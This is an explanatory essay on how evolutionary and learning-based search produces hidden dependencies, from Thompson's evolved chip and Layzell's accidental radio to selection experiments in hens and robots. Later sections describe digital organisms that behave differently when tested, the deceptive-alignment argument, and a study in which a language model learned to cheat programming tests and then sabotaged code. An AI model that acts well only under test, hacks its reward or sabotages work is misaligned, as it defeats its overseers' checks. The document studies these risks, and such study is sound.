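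Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of them had any wired path to the output. A program also fixed the output of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and kept each change that did not lower the score. This left 32 cells that mattered, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, in the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit's performance, although its result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

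Later measurements showed that whenever the input is high, all activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds after the input drops, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing relies on a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended ability of wires and components to store small amounts of charge.

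### Other temperatures and other chips

During evolution the chip's temperature was about 31°C ± 5°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady. The circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

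Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. In 1996 he only suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip. Later tests on a nominally identical chip found worse performance, though not a complete failure.

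Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found much larger effects on modern chips. They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of almost 6 per cent. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two produced no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. However, this oscillator was unsteady even under normal conditions, so a well-evolved circuit would probably be affected less.

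*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a replication of the tone experiment on a modern chip. Thompson's chip went out of production long ago, and without this replication, his result could have been peculiar to that model.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors to set the frequency. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a large output signal, even if it was only noise. This let selection favour some circuits over others before any of them oscillated. In 10 of 20 runs, he got an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

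Some other circuits scored well but, on examination, did not oscillate stably. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers in the laboratory. The signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The output voltage of many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also rose when someone held a hand close to them.

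The radio was an exploit, but the successful oscillators are more worrying because they did what Layzell wanted. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed their frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground, and stopped working without it.

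### Why selection produces hidden dependence

As with less surprising evolved solutions, selection could act only on how these circuits behaved under the test conditions. The score is a function F(x, c), where x is the genome and c is everything else that might affect the result, such as temperature, supply voltage, the particular chip and the equipment in the room. If c has the same value c₀ throughout the run, selection depends only on F(x, c₀), so it cannot penalise a circuit that would fail with the soldering iron unplugged.

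Selection may even favour the fragile circuit. If a stray electrical effect makes the output slightly steadier, mutations that use it raise the score. Human designers normally exclude such effects. Thompson explains that they divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can work out what the whole will do. His genetic algorithm did not need these restrictions. He thought this freedom also explained why the circuit used so little silicon, although he admitted that a brilliant designer might do as well.

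Several minor dependencies can add up to a large risk. Suppose a solution relies on ten unlisted conditions, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding where the solution is used. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during evolution. Thompson's circuit already worked across the ten-degree range in which it evolved. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this need not slow evolution down. He later built such a test environment, called the Evolvatron. But this approach can only remove dependence on conditions that somebody thinks to vary, and few engineers would have thought to include a soldering iron.

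Another option is to evolve the circuit again when conditions change. Tech Briefs describes a simulated logic gate that evolved at 27°C and deteriorated when its temperature rose to 180°C. Further evolution at the higher temperature almost restored its function. This could help on a spacecraft that nobody can repair, but the new circuit may have hidden dependencies of its own.

### From simulation to reality

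Evolving controllers on real robots is slow and can damage the robots, so researchers usually start in simulation. A controller that works in the simulator often works less well on the real robot, a problem known as the *reality gap*. It can occur even without the simulator bugs described above, because every simulator leaves something out. If the simulated floor always has the same friction, a walking controller can come to depend on that exact value.

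The gap between simulation and reality is small when the simulator models everything that matters. NASA's antenna evolved in simulation and passed its tests because engineers understand the physics of a bent wire well. The gap was larger for Layzell's evolved transistor oscillators. He simulated them with all the parasitic capacitance he expected in the real circuits, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

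Adding noise to a simulator can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with different amounts of noise. The real robot behaved most like the simulated one when the noise was realistic. The noise prevented the controllers from relying on exact values that existed only in the simulator.

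Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a more direct approach in 2013. They suspected that the controllers with the best simulated scores were often the ones that exploited badly modelled physics. Their algorithm therefore searched for the best trade-offs, called the Pareto front, between a high score in simulation and a small expected difference between simulation and reality. To estimate that difference, it occasionally tested a controller on the real robot and used the results to predict how well others would transfer. The method needed only about ten real trials to find good controllers for navigation on a wheeled robot and walking on a four-legged one.

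That is far fewer than the thousands of candidates in a typical run. But it measures how efficiently the method finds a controller that works on one robot in one laboratory, not how reliable the controller is afterwards.

### What a finite number of tests can show

Suppose an evolved controller fails in a fraction p of all trials, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

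p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 1,000 the limit is about 0.3 per cent, so a system that passes all 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about one in 330. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six months with Thompson's five-second test.

The trials must also have played no part in selection. Thompson's run involved about 250,000 evaluations. Suppose a search tests that many different candidates 1,000 times each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 1 per cent. Each has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.004 per cent, of passing every trial, so about 11 will do so by luck. The formula would wrongly put the failure rate of those 11 below 0.3 per cent.

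A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If all 1,000 trials use one chip in one laboratory, they provide a lot of evidence about random errors on that chip but only one observation of how the circuit performs on different chips. For that question, n is the number of chips tested, however many times each is run, so n = 1 and the formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent.

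Testing every possible input avoids these statistical limits, but it is rarely practical. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Tests of an analogue circuit would also have to cover temperature, supply voltage and earlier inputs.

Finite testing limits confidence in conventional designs too, but their engineers can use a model to predict which conditions should matter. They can then test the extremes and have some reason to expect safe behaviour in between. Partly understanding an evolved design can also give some reason for confidence beyond the tested conditions. Some electronic circuits behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, which a short fitness test would never detect. Although the core of its timing mechanism remains unexplained, Thompson's circuit is very unlikely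 to build up slowly towards failure, because its logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high.

### When evolved results are readable

All 1,800 bits of Thompson's genome were available, but reading them did not explain the circuit because its behaviour also depended on the silicon. A line of Python means nearly the same thing on every computer, so evolved programs and formulas are much easier to understand, provided they are short and use operations with fixed definitions.

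Reading can reveal faults that testing misses. Suppose a search for a formula for a vehicle's stopping distance d, in metres at a speed of v metres per second, returns:

d = v²/14 + 0.01/(v − 40)

At speeds up to 30 metres per second, the second term changes the answer by no more than a millimetre, so the formula would pass any ordinary test in that range. But anyone who reads the formula can see that it divides by zero at 40 metres per second. They can then delete the second term and keep the rest.

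Engineers can check AlphaEvolve's programs in the same way, but they have to read the code itself, because the comments describe only what each edit was meant to do. This gets harder as programs grow to hundreds of lines. If the result is a neural network, the genome may be a list of billions of weights, and engineers can read each number but learn almost nothing from the list about how the network works.

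People can sometimes verify a solution without understanding it if they have an exact specification of what it must do. A program can multiply out AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices and confirm that every term of the product is correct. The result then holds for all such matrices, including those nobody has tested. No such check exists for a walking robot, because nobody has an exact description of all the places it will walk.

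Designers can also restrict the search to solutions they know how to analyse, for example by requiring a clock in every circuit. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that such constraints make circuits easier to understand, but point out that the search then loses the advantages of unconventional designs. For most products the constraints still seem worthwhile, because a circuit that saves some silicon but works on only one chip is of little use to a manufacturer.

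### Lehman's five safety problems

In his chapter, Lehman considers what would have to change before evolved systems could routinely work among people. He takes five problems, including reward hacking and negative side effects, from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues and applies them to an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller.

| Problem | How it could arise | Possible approaches |
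|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot reaches its goal but causes damage on the way | Let people choose the parents; penalise changes to the surroundings; accept a good enough score instead of seeking the maximum |
| Reward hacking | The robot earns its score without cleaning the office | Use human judgement, demonstrations or a learned model of human preferences to guide selection |
| Scalable oversight | Careful inspection is expensive, so a person only glances at the room, and the robot hides dirt under a rug | Estimate most scores with a learned model and save the expensive tests for selected candidates |
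| Safe exploration | A mutated controller does serious damage before selection can remove it | Use mutations that change behaviour only slightly; train a model on human interventions to block dangerous actions |
| Distributional shift | The robot meets a situation that never occurred in training | Vary conditions during evolution; let the robot learn from its mistakes; call a person or switch to a safe controller in unfamiliar situations |

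Thompson's circuit is a case of distributional shift, because its conditions changed after it evolved. Lehman notes that researchers often test an evolved robot controller only in the situations in which it evolved, so they may not know how badly it would behave elsewhere. Most simulated worlds also contain nothing a robot could break. He therefore proposes new standard tasks, such as mazes with deep holes or fragile objects, and environments that gradually change during a run.

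Safe exploration remains a problem even if the fitness function is perfect, because a penalty for breaking vases affects selection only after a robot has broken one. Lehman thinks the problem may be impossible to solve without human oversight. The alternatives are a model of the world that reliably recognises every catastrophe, or labelled examples of every way one could happen. Both require extensive knowledge of the setting.

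He thinks human choice during evolution could help with nearly all of the five problems. Choosing parents by hand is tiring, so he suggests training models to predict people's choices or sharing the work among many people. Human choice would help when a fault is visible, but it would not have exposed the hidden dependencies in Thompson's circuit, whose output looked perfect on the oscilloscope.

Evolution can also help with testing. Lehman cites work that evolved varied images that a neural network confidently misidentified, and he suggests evolving difficult scenarios for robots in the same way. This should find rare failures faster than random testing, but only among scenarios that the encoding can represent. The chapter mostly proposes research and reports no new experiments, so it gives little evidence of how well these approaches work for evolved systems.

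### Does evolution make solutions fragile?

Six years later, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that evolution can be much better than current machine learning at dealing with the unexpected. They focus on *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which covers future events that nobody can assign a probability to because nobody has thought of them. The confidence limit for 1,000 trials does not account for such events.

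One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread quickly, outcompeted native species and blocked water pipes, although its ancestors had never lived there. By comparison, they thought in early 2025 that it would be extremely ambitious to expect a self-driving car trained only on American data to drive in Britain.

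Lehman and colleagues attribute the difference to two strategies. Most machine learning uses "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect the problems they can foresee, train one system on them and then release it. Biological evolution uses "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different ways of living, and unforeseen events eliminate those that fail. New species also change the conditions for others, so the filter keeps changing. Lehman and colleagues add that optimising hard against the foreseen problems can make a system more brittle, because it comes to depend on the developers' assumptions being true.

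This does not contradict the evidence from Thompson and Layzell, because an ordinary genetic algorithm is much closer to anticipate-and-train. It has a fixed score and a fixed test, and the user normally keeps only the best candidate. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that organisms in stable environments can become highly specialised, while general solutions appear only where conditions vary a lot. Thompson's chip gives a small example of the value of diversity. When he moved the evolved circuits to another region of the chip, one that was not the original winner worked almost perfectly, and he would have lost it if he had kept only the winner.

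The biological examples probably exaggerate how robust individual organisms are, because people notice the species that spread through a new continent, while those that arrive and die out leave little trace. The filter also works by letting failures happen. A lineage can survive the loss of most of its members, but an office cannot accept that failure rate from its cleaning robots. Lehman and colleagues do not claim that evolutionary algorithms are generally superior, and they suggest that other kinds of machine learning could also adopt diversify-and-filter. Engineers can use it most safely in a simulation or a closed test site, where failed candidates can do no harm, but the candidates are then tested only against surprises that the site can produce.

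## Traits that selection produces without being asked

Results from a test site are even less informative when a candidate behaves differently there than elsewhere. Selection alone can produce this difference, even when the test measures the right quantity.

### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory, evolve to withstand harmful mutations when the mutation rate is high. Performing certain tasks makes the organisms' code run faster, so they also copy faster. Ofria tried to keep these gains in speed from confounding his results. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the system paused at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

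Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that every test used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they showed no improvement in the test and passed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied quickly.

The organisms could evolve this behavior without knowing anything about the test. Suppose one in 1,000 of the mutations that speed up copying also switches copying off when the test inputs appear. Normally that side effect would be useless and stay rare. Ofria's filter deleted the organisms with the other 999 mutations, which left the one remaining mutant with no faster competitors. The two changes could also arise separately, since stopping for inputs that occur only in the test doesn't slow an organism's copying elsewhere.

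Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that an organism could no longer tell the two environments apart. This helped, but the rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability q has a 1 − q chance of not performing it during the test. If it survives, it benefits a fraction q of the time. In this simplified picture, its average gain is proportional to:

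q × (1 − q)

The gain is largest when q is one half, which is also the example Lehman and colleagues give. Repeating the test would have reduced the problem but not ended it. If an organism had to pass k tests in a row, the gain would be q × (1 − q)^k, which is largest at q = 1/(k + 1). With ten tests, the best strategy is to perform the task about 9 per cent of the time, and the maximum gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.035, which selection can still act on.

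The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent and remove any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This measured copying in the same environment where copying brought an advantage, so an organism could pass only by copying slowly there, which gained it nothing. However, the method lets candidates act for real before anything stops them, so using it with a robot would raise the problem of safe exploration.

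Lehman and colleagues list this case among the misspecified fitness functions. The label fits only loosely, because copying rate was what Ofria needed to control. He measured it in the wrong place, and a better formula for the rate would not have helped.

### Breeding from the best hens

Measuring in the right place is not always enough either. Laying hens often live several to a cage, and a farmer wants the whole cage to produce many eggs. The hens that lay the most may do so partly by pecking their cage mates and competing with them for food. If the farmer breeds from those hens to raise output, their daughters may inherit that behaviour along with the capacity to lay.

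Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how selection can then make the trait worse. They divide an animal's genetic influence into a direct effect A_D on its own result and a social effect A_S on the result of each group mate. In a group of n animals, the total effect of one animal's genes is:

T = A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

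Suppose that an aggressive hen in a cage of five lays 20 more eggs a year than she would if she were calm, but her pecking makes each of her four cage mates lay 10 fewer. She lowers the cage's total by 20 eggs, yet she lays 30 more than any calm hen in the cage, because she gains 20 and avoids the loss of 10 that her pecking causes the others. A breeder who picks the best layers will pick her. Once every hen is aggressive, each lays 20 fewer eggs than if all were calm.

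Whether breeding from the best individuals helps or harms depends on how closely the group mates are related. If r is their relatedness, the response to selection has the same sign as:

r × Var(T) + (1 − r) × [Var(A_D) + (n − 1) × Cov(A_D, A_S)]

The covariance is negative when animals that do well tend to harm the others. In a cage of five hens with a direct variance of 1, a social variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.4, Var(T) is 1.8 and the part in square brackets is −0.6. If the hens are unrelated, selecting for higher egg production lowers it. With half-sisters (r = 0.25) the two terms cancel, and with full sisters (r = 0.5) the response is positive. Relatedness helps because a hen with genes for pecking probably shares her cage with sisters who also carry them, so the pecking lowers her own score too.

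This reversal has happened in experiments. Ellen and colleagues cite work on flour beetles in which individual selection for a larger population produced a smaller one in the next generation. In Japanese quail, one line bred only for direct effects on body weight gained no weight over 23 cycles of selection, while deaths rose by about 0.32 per hatch. A second line, bred for both direct and social effects, gained about half a gram per hatch. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a study of rabbits, reports these results with standard errors nearly half the size of each change, so the exact amounts are uncertain, although the direction agrees with the theory.

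A breeder could instead watch the hens and reject those that peck. In one experiment, this reduced feather pecking within three generations, but watching every bird takes too much time for a commercial programme. It also selects only against pecking, although a hen's own genes also affect whether she dies from being pecked.

### Muir's group selection

The American geneticist William Muir changed what competed. In an experiment that began in 1982, he put each cockerel's family of White Leghorn hens in a cage together and kept or rejected the family as a unit. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports these annual results for the selected line:

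| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time roughly doubled, while the laying rate rose by less than a third and egg weight did not change. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation, which Muir considered the most surprising result.

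He also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. Its mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1 per cent, practically the same as that of the selected hens in shared cages. Muir concluded that trimming the beaks of the selected hens, a common precaution against pecking, would probably not reduce deaths further.

Popular accounts often add a more dramatic comparison. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a second line, bred from the most productive individual hens, whose egg production fell. Muir's abstract mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected one. His results show that selecting families worked, but the beetles and the quail are stronger evidence that selecting individuals would have backfired. The unselected hens also lived alone, so they can't be used to tell how much mortality in shared cages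 might have fallen over the years for other reasons, such as better care. The drop from 68 to 8.8 per cent is probably too large for such reasons to explain most of it.

Keeping relatives together matters as well as scoring them together. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selected quail on both their own results and their group's. Body weight increased ten times as fast in groups of relatives as in random groups, and mortality was 6.6 per cent compared with 8.5. They estimated that basing only 20 per cent of the selection score on the group's result would have come close to the best possible response. But selecting among families also increases inbreeding, so Ellen and colleagues recommend limiting how closely related the parents may be.

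### Robots with misleading lights

The same choice arises in a genetic algorithm whenever candidates share an environment. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten robots in a three-metre-wide square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the other robots could see, but using this light neither earned nor lost points.

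At most eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked being pushed away. Floreano and colleagues varied whether group members were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the best individuals or the members of the best groups became parents. They ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations and compared it with runs in which the lights did not work.

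| Group members | Parents chosen from | Effect of working lights |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best groups | Higher scores |
| Identical | Best individuals | Higher scores |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Higher scores |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower scores |

In the first combination, the robots evolved to signal near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in eight. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197. Even so, no run switched from one system to the other during the last 200 generations. Changing only a robot's signal or only its response would have led to misread signals within the group.

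Unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to shine their lights far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots at first lit up at random. Because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and approaching it led robots to food. Lighting up elsewhere then drew competitors away. As a group, the robots did worse than robots without lights.

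Group selection can also lower performance, though. When the lights did not work, unrelated robots selected by group scored lowest of the four combinations. This may be because poor foragers in a mixed group reproduce as often as good ones, which weakens selection among individuals. Whether to score individuals or groups therefore depends on how much the candidates can affect one another.

A follow-up looked more closely at how the robots came to hide the food. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, again selected unrelated robots by their individual scores. To measure how much the blue light revealed, they divided a robot's view into four quarters, ranked these by brightness, and recorded the share p_q of the time that the food lay in the quarter of rank q. The information in the light is:

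I = (ln 4 + Σ p_q ln p_q)/ln 4

The value is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in a quarter of the same rank. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. The food would give that value if, for example, it were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time.

The robots then evolved to emit less light, especially near the food, and the information in the light fell sharply over the next 30 generations but never reached zero. As the light became less informative, the robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near the food lost less. Selection against lighting up there weakened until new mutations restored the behaviour as fast as selection removed it. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half of the time.

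Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by cutting its rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots at the food then lit up 8 per cent of the time instead of 12. But more robots stayed at the food, so the light carried about as much information as before.

Words such as "deceptive" and "hide" describe the effect the lights had on other robots. In the earlier experiment, each controller was a network with ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connections, too small to plan or to represent what another robot believed. Selection adjusted the connection weights, and the combination that got a robot the most food happened to mislead the others.

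### Goals that stand in for fitness

A more capable candidate might contain something closer to a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider what happens when a search process finds a system that is itself a search process. They call the outer process the base optimiser and the system it finds a *mesa-optimiser*. In their sense, an optimiser looks through possible actions or plans for one that ranks highly by an objective represented inside it. Their argument has four main premises:

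1. **Some tasks favour systems that search.** If situations vary enough, storing a good response to each one takes too much space. A system that works out a response when it needs one can be smaller and can handle more cases.
2. **The outer process does not write the inner objective.** It scores what the system does and keeps whatever makes the score rise.
3. **Several objectives can produce the same behaviour during training.** If sweet things are always nutritious, a system that seeks sweetness behaves just like one that seeks nutrition. The outer process may settle on the stand-in if it is simpler or easier to reach.
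4. **The objectives can come apart in new conditions.** The system may then still search competently, but for the stand-in.

Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it produced people who want food, sex, comfort and the company of their children, because in the past those wants led to surviving offspring often enough. Today people use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them, and few mind that this doesn't maximise their number of descendants. Incompetence doesn't explain the change, since designing a contraceptive takes considerable intelligence.

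Hubinger and colleagues add a case they call *deceptive alignment*. A system has a reason to do what its trainers want until the danger of modification has passed if its objective concerns the distant future, it understands that training could change this objective, and it expects training to end. Its behaviour would resemble that of Ofria's organisms, which also behaved differently under test than elsewhere. But the organisms met none of these conditions. Their case shows that good behaviour under test can be misleading even without a goal, and it is not evidence that evolution tends to produce goals.

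The third and fourth premises are the easiest to demonstrate. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its ability but pursued the wrong thing. However, the agent may not have used any search, because a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour. The first premise remains the most speculative. Hubinger and colleagues presented their argument as a possibility to investigate and did not claim to know how likely it was.

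### Whether evolution is a good guide

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human example compares the wrong things. Evolution selects genomes, and a genome does not contain a person's values. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while a brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The genome can specify how the brain learns and which sensations are rewarding, but a person has to learn the rest during life.

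Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's connections directly. On this view, training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and evolution to the engineer's choice of architecture and training method. Most of what a person learns disappears at death unless culture passes it on, so each new brain has to start mostly from scratch, whereas each update to a network builds on all the earlier ones.

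Pope also disputes the usual reading of cases like the taste for ice cream. People alive today grew up with ice cream, ate it and found it rewarding, rather than forming their desires on the savannah and encountering it later. Pope therefore sees their taste for it as an example of a system learning to want what its training rewarded, and a much weaker example of an old goal persisting in new conditions.

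This is a good reason not to use humanity to estimate how often trained networks will acquire the wrong goals. It weakens the argument itself less, because the second and third premises don't depend on genomes. Any method that scores only behaviour has trouble distinguishing two objectives that produce the same behaviour. Methods differ in which of the two they are more likely to find, and we can't infer from the human case which one gradient descent favours.

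Whether the objection applies to evolutionary algorithms depends on what the genome encodes. The robots' genomes specified every connection in their controllers, and the evolution strategies that tune language models also change the weights directly, so neither has the gap that Pope describes. The networks that Ellefsen and his colleagues evolved are closer to the human case, because they had to learn about food and poison during their lifetimes.

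An experiment at the AI company Anthropic gives some support to each side. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and sabotage code in other settings, which nobody had rewarded. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent with tools.

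The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable in those tasks. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The wider misbehaviour in the first run fits Hubinger's concern that training can produce tendencies beyond the rewarded behaviour. The effect of the prompt favours Pope, since it suggests that the outcome depended on what the model had already learned to associate with cheating, and natural selection had no comparable way to influence how an animal's behaviour would generalise. However, the score was faulty from the start, so the experiment does not show that a sound score would have had the same side effects.

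## Programs that copy themselves and the dispute over evolvable AI

In the training runs that Hubinger and Pope argue about, people decide what to reward, even if the result surprises them. Ofria had less control over his digital organisms, which copied themselves. His test could only delete some of the copies. Without the test, selection would have depended only on how well they copied themselves.

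### Selection without a fitness function

In an ecosystem setting, a program's fitness is the number of lasting copies it leaves. Suppose each copy of a program makes b new copies per round on average and has a probability d of disappearing. The expected number of copies then changes from n to:

n × (1 + b − d)

Any trait that raises b or lowers d will spread, whether or not anyone benefits from it or notices it. If two programs both have a d of 0.1, but the first has a b of 0.21 and the second has a b of 0.20, the ratio of the first program's copies to the second's grows by a factor of about 8,500 in 1,000 rounds.

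Programs that share a memory compete for space and can sometimes run each other's code. Their b and d therefore depend on which other programs are present, whereas a nozzle's thrust doesn't depend on the other nozzles in the population. A trait that spreads now may become a handicap once the other programs change.

The designer also loses the usual remedy of rewriting the score, which Krcah used when his creatures exploited his measure of jumping. An ecosystem setting has no score, so people can only change the surroundings, for example by limiting how much memory, or which parts of it, a program may use.

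### Tierra

The best-known system of this kind is Tierra, which the American biologist Thomas Ray published in 1991. Ray started with hand-written programs that could already copy themselves (Ray, 1995, *TIERRA*). The programs run on a simulated computer and compete for its memory and processor time. Copying can introduce errors, which are the mutations (*What is artificial life?*, 2020). When the memory is nearly full, the system deletes programs, usually the oldest first.

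The first program had 80 instructions and worked in five steps:

1. Find its own beginning and end in memory, and record its location and size.
2. Request a free block of memory of the same size.
3. Call its copy procedure, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. Release the copy as a separate program with its own simulated processor.
5. Go back to step 2.

A program in Tierra calls a procedure by giving a short pattern of instructions, and the processor searches nearby memory for a match. Programs cannot write in each other's blocks of memory, but they can run the code there. Ray describes a mutant of 45 instructions that had lost the copy procedure and could not reproduce alone. If one of the original programs was close enough, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, the mutant's processor found that program's copy procedure and ran it. The processor still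 held the mutant's location and size, so the procedure copied the mutant.

Ray calls such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A parasite copies 45 instructions instead of 80, so with equal processor time it can reproduce nearly 1.8 times as fast as its host. But it needs hosts within reach, so its advantage shrinks as it displaces them.

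Hosts also evolved resistance to the parasites. Ray's pictures of one run show hosts dominating a memory of 60,000 bytes at first. Parasites then become common and hosts rare, while a few immune hosts of 79 instructions appear. The immune hosts push the parasites to one end and finally dominate the memory, with the parasites close to extinction. Ray (1995) also lists parasites that got around the immunity.

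Some hosts went further and used the parasites' processors to copy themselves. Ray's *hyper-parasites* (1995) describes one that differed from the first program by 19 instructions. Its copy procedure jumped into the host's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the program that called it, so a parasite's processor that entered the procedure never got back to the parasite's code. The host also measured itself again after every copy. When the parasite's processor ran that code, the host's location and size replaced the parasite's, and from then on the processor made copies of the host. In a 1996 account, Ray adds that such a host can produce two offspring at once and that these hosts can quickly eliminate the parasites.

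This left communities of nearly identical programs. Ray reports that some evolved to reproduce only in groups, using code in their neighbours, and that cheating programs then invaded the groups.

Since a program of 45 instructions cannot plan, Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without intelligence. However, this form of parasitism was possible only because Ray let programs run each other's code. He also wrote the first copying program, so Tierra does not show how likely such a program is to arise by accident.

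### Open-ended search

Some AI researchers want to put the inventiveness of systems like Tierra to practical use. Their approach, *open-ended search*, has no fixed goal or planned end and is meant to keep producing things that are both new and interesting. Novelty search is one ingredient. A fuller example is POET, a 2019 program that generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers while training them. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, so the tasks change along with the solutions.

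In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity in such searches. A search whose results people could fully predict would produce nothing new to them. Restrictions make the results more predictable but also rule out discoveries. For instance, a rule that robots must stay upright would have excluded the gait in which Cully's robot walked on its elbows.

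Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that open-ended AI is hard to predict and control because it keeps changing and builds on its own output. Testing the first thousand products gives limited information about the next thousand, since the search favours products unlike earlier ones.

The trade-off is less severe if the restrictions limit where the products run instead of which designs are allowed. A search inside a closed simulator can try strange designs without harming anyone, and people then decide which ones to release. This keeps the search in a breeder setting, at least until a released product does something it never did in the simulator.

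### The argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI is already subject to natural selection, even if no laboratory loses control of its systems. He reasoned that AI meets the three conditions for evolution: systems exist in many versions, some versions do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones.

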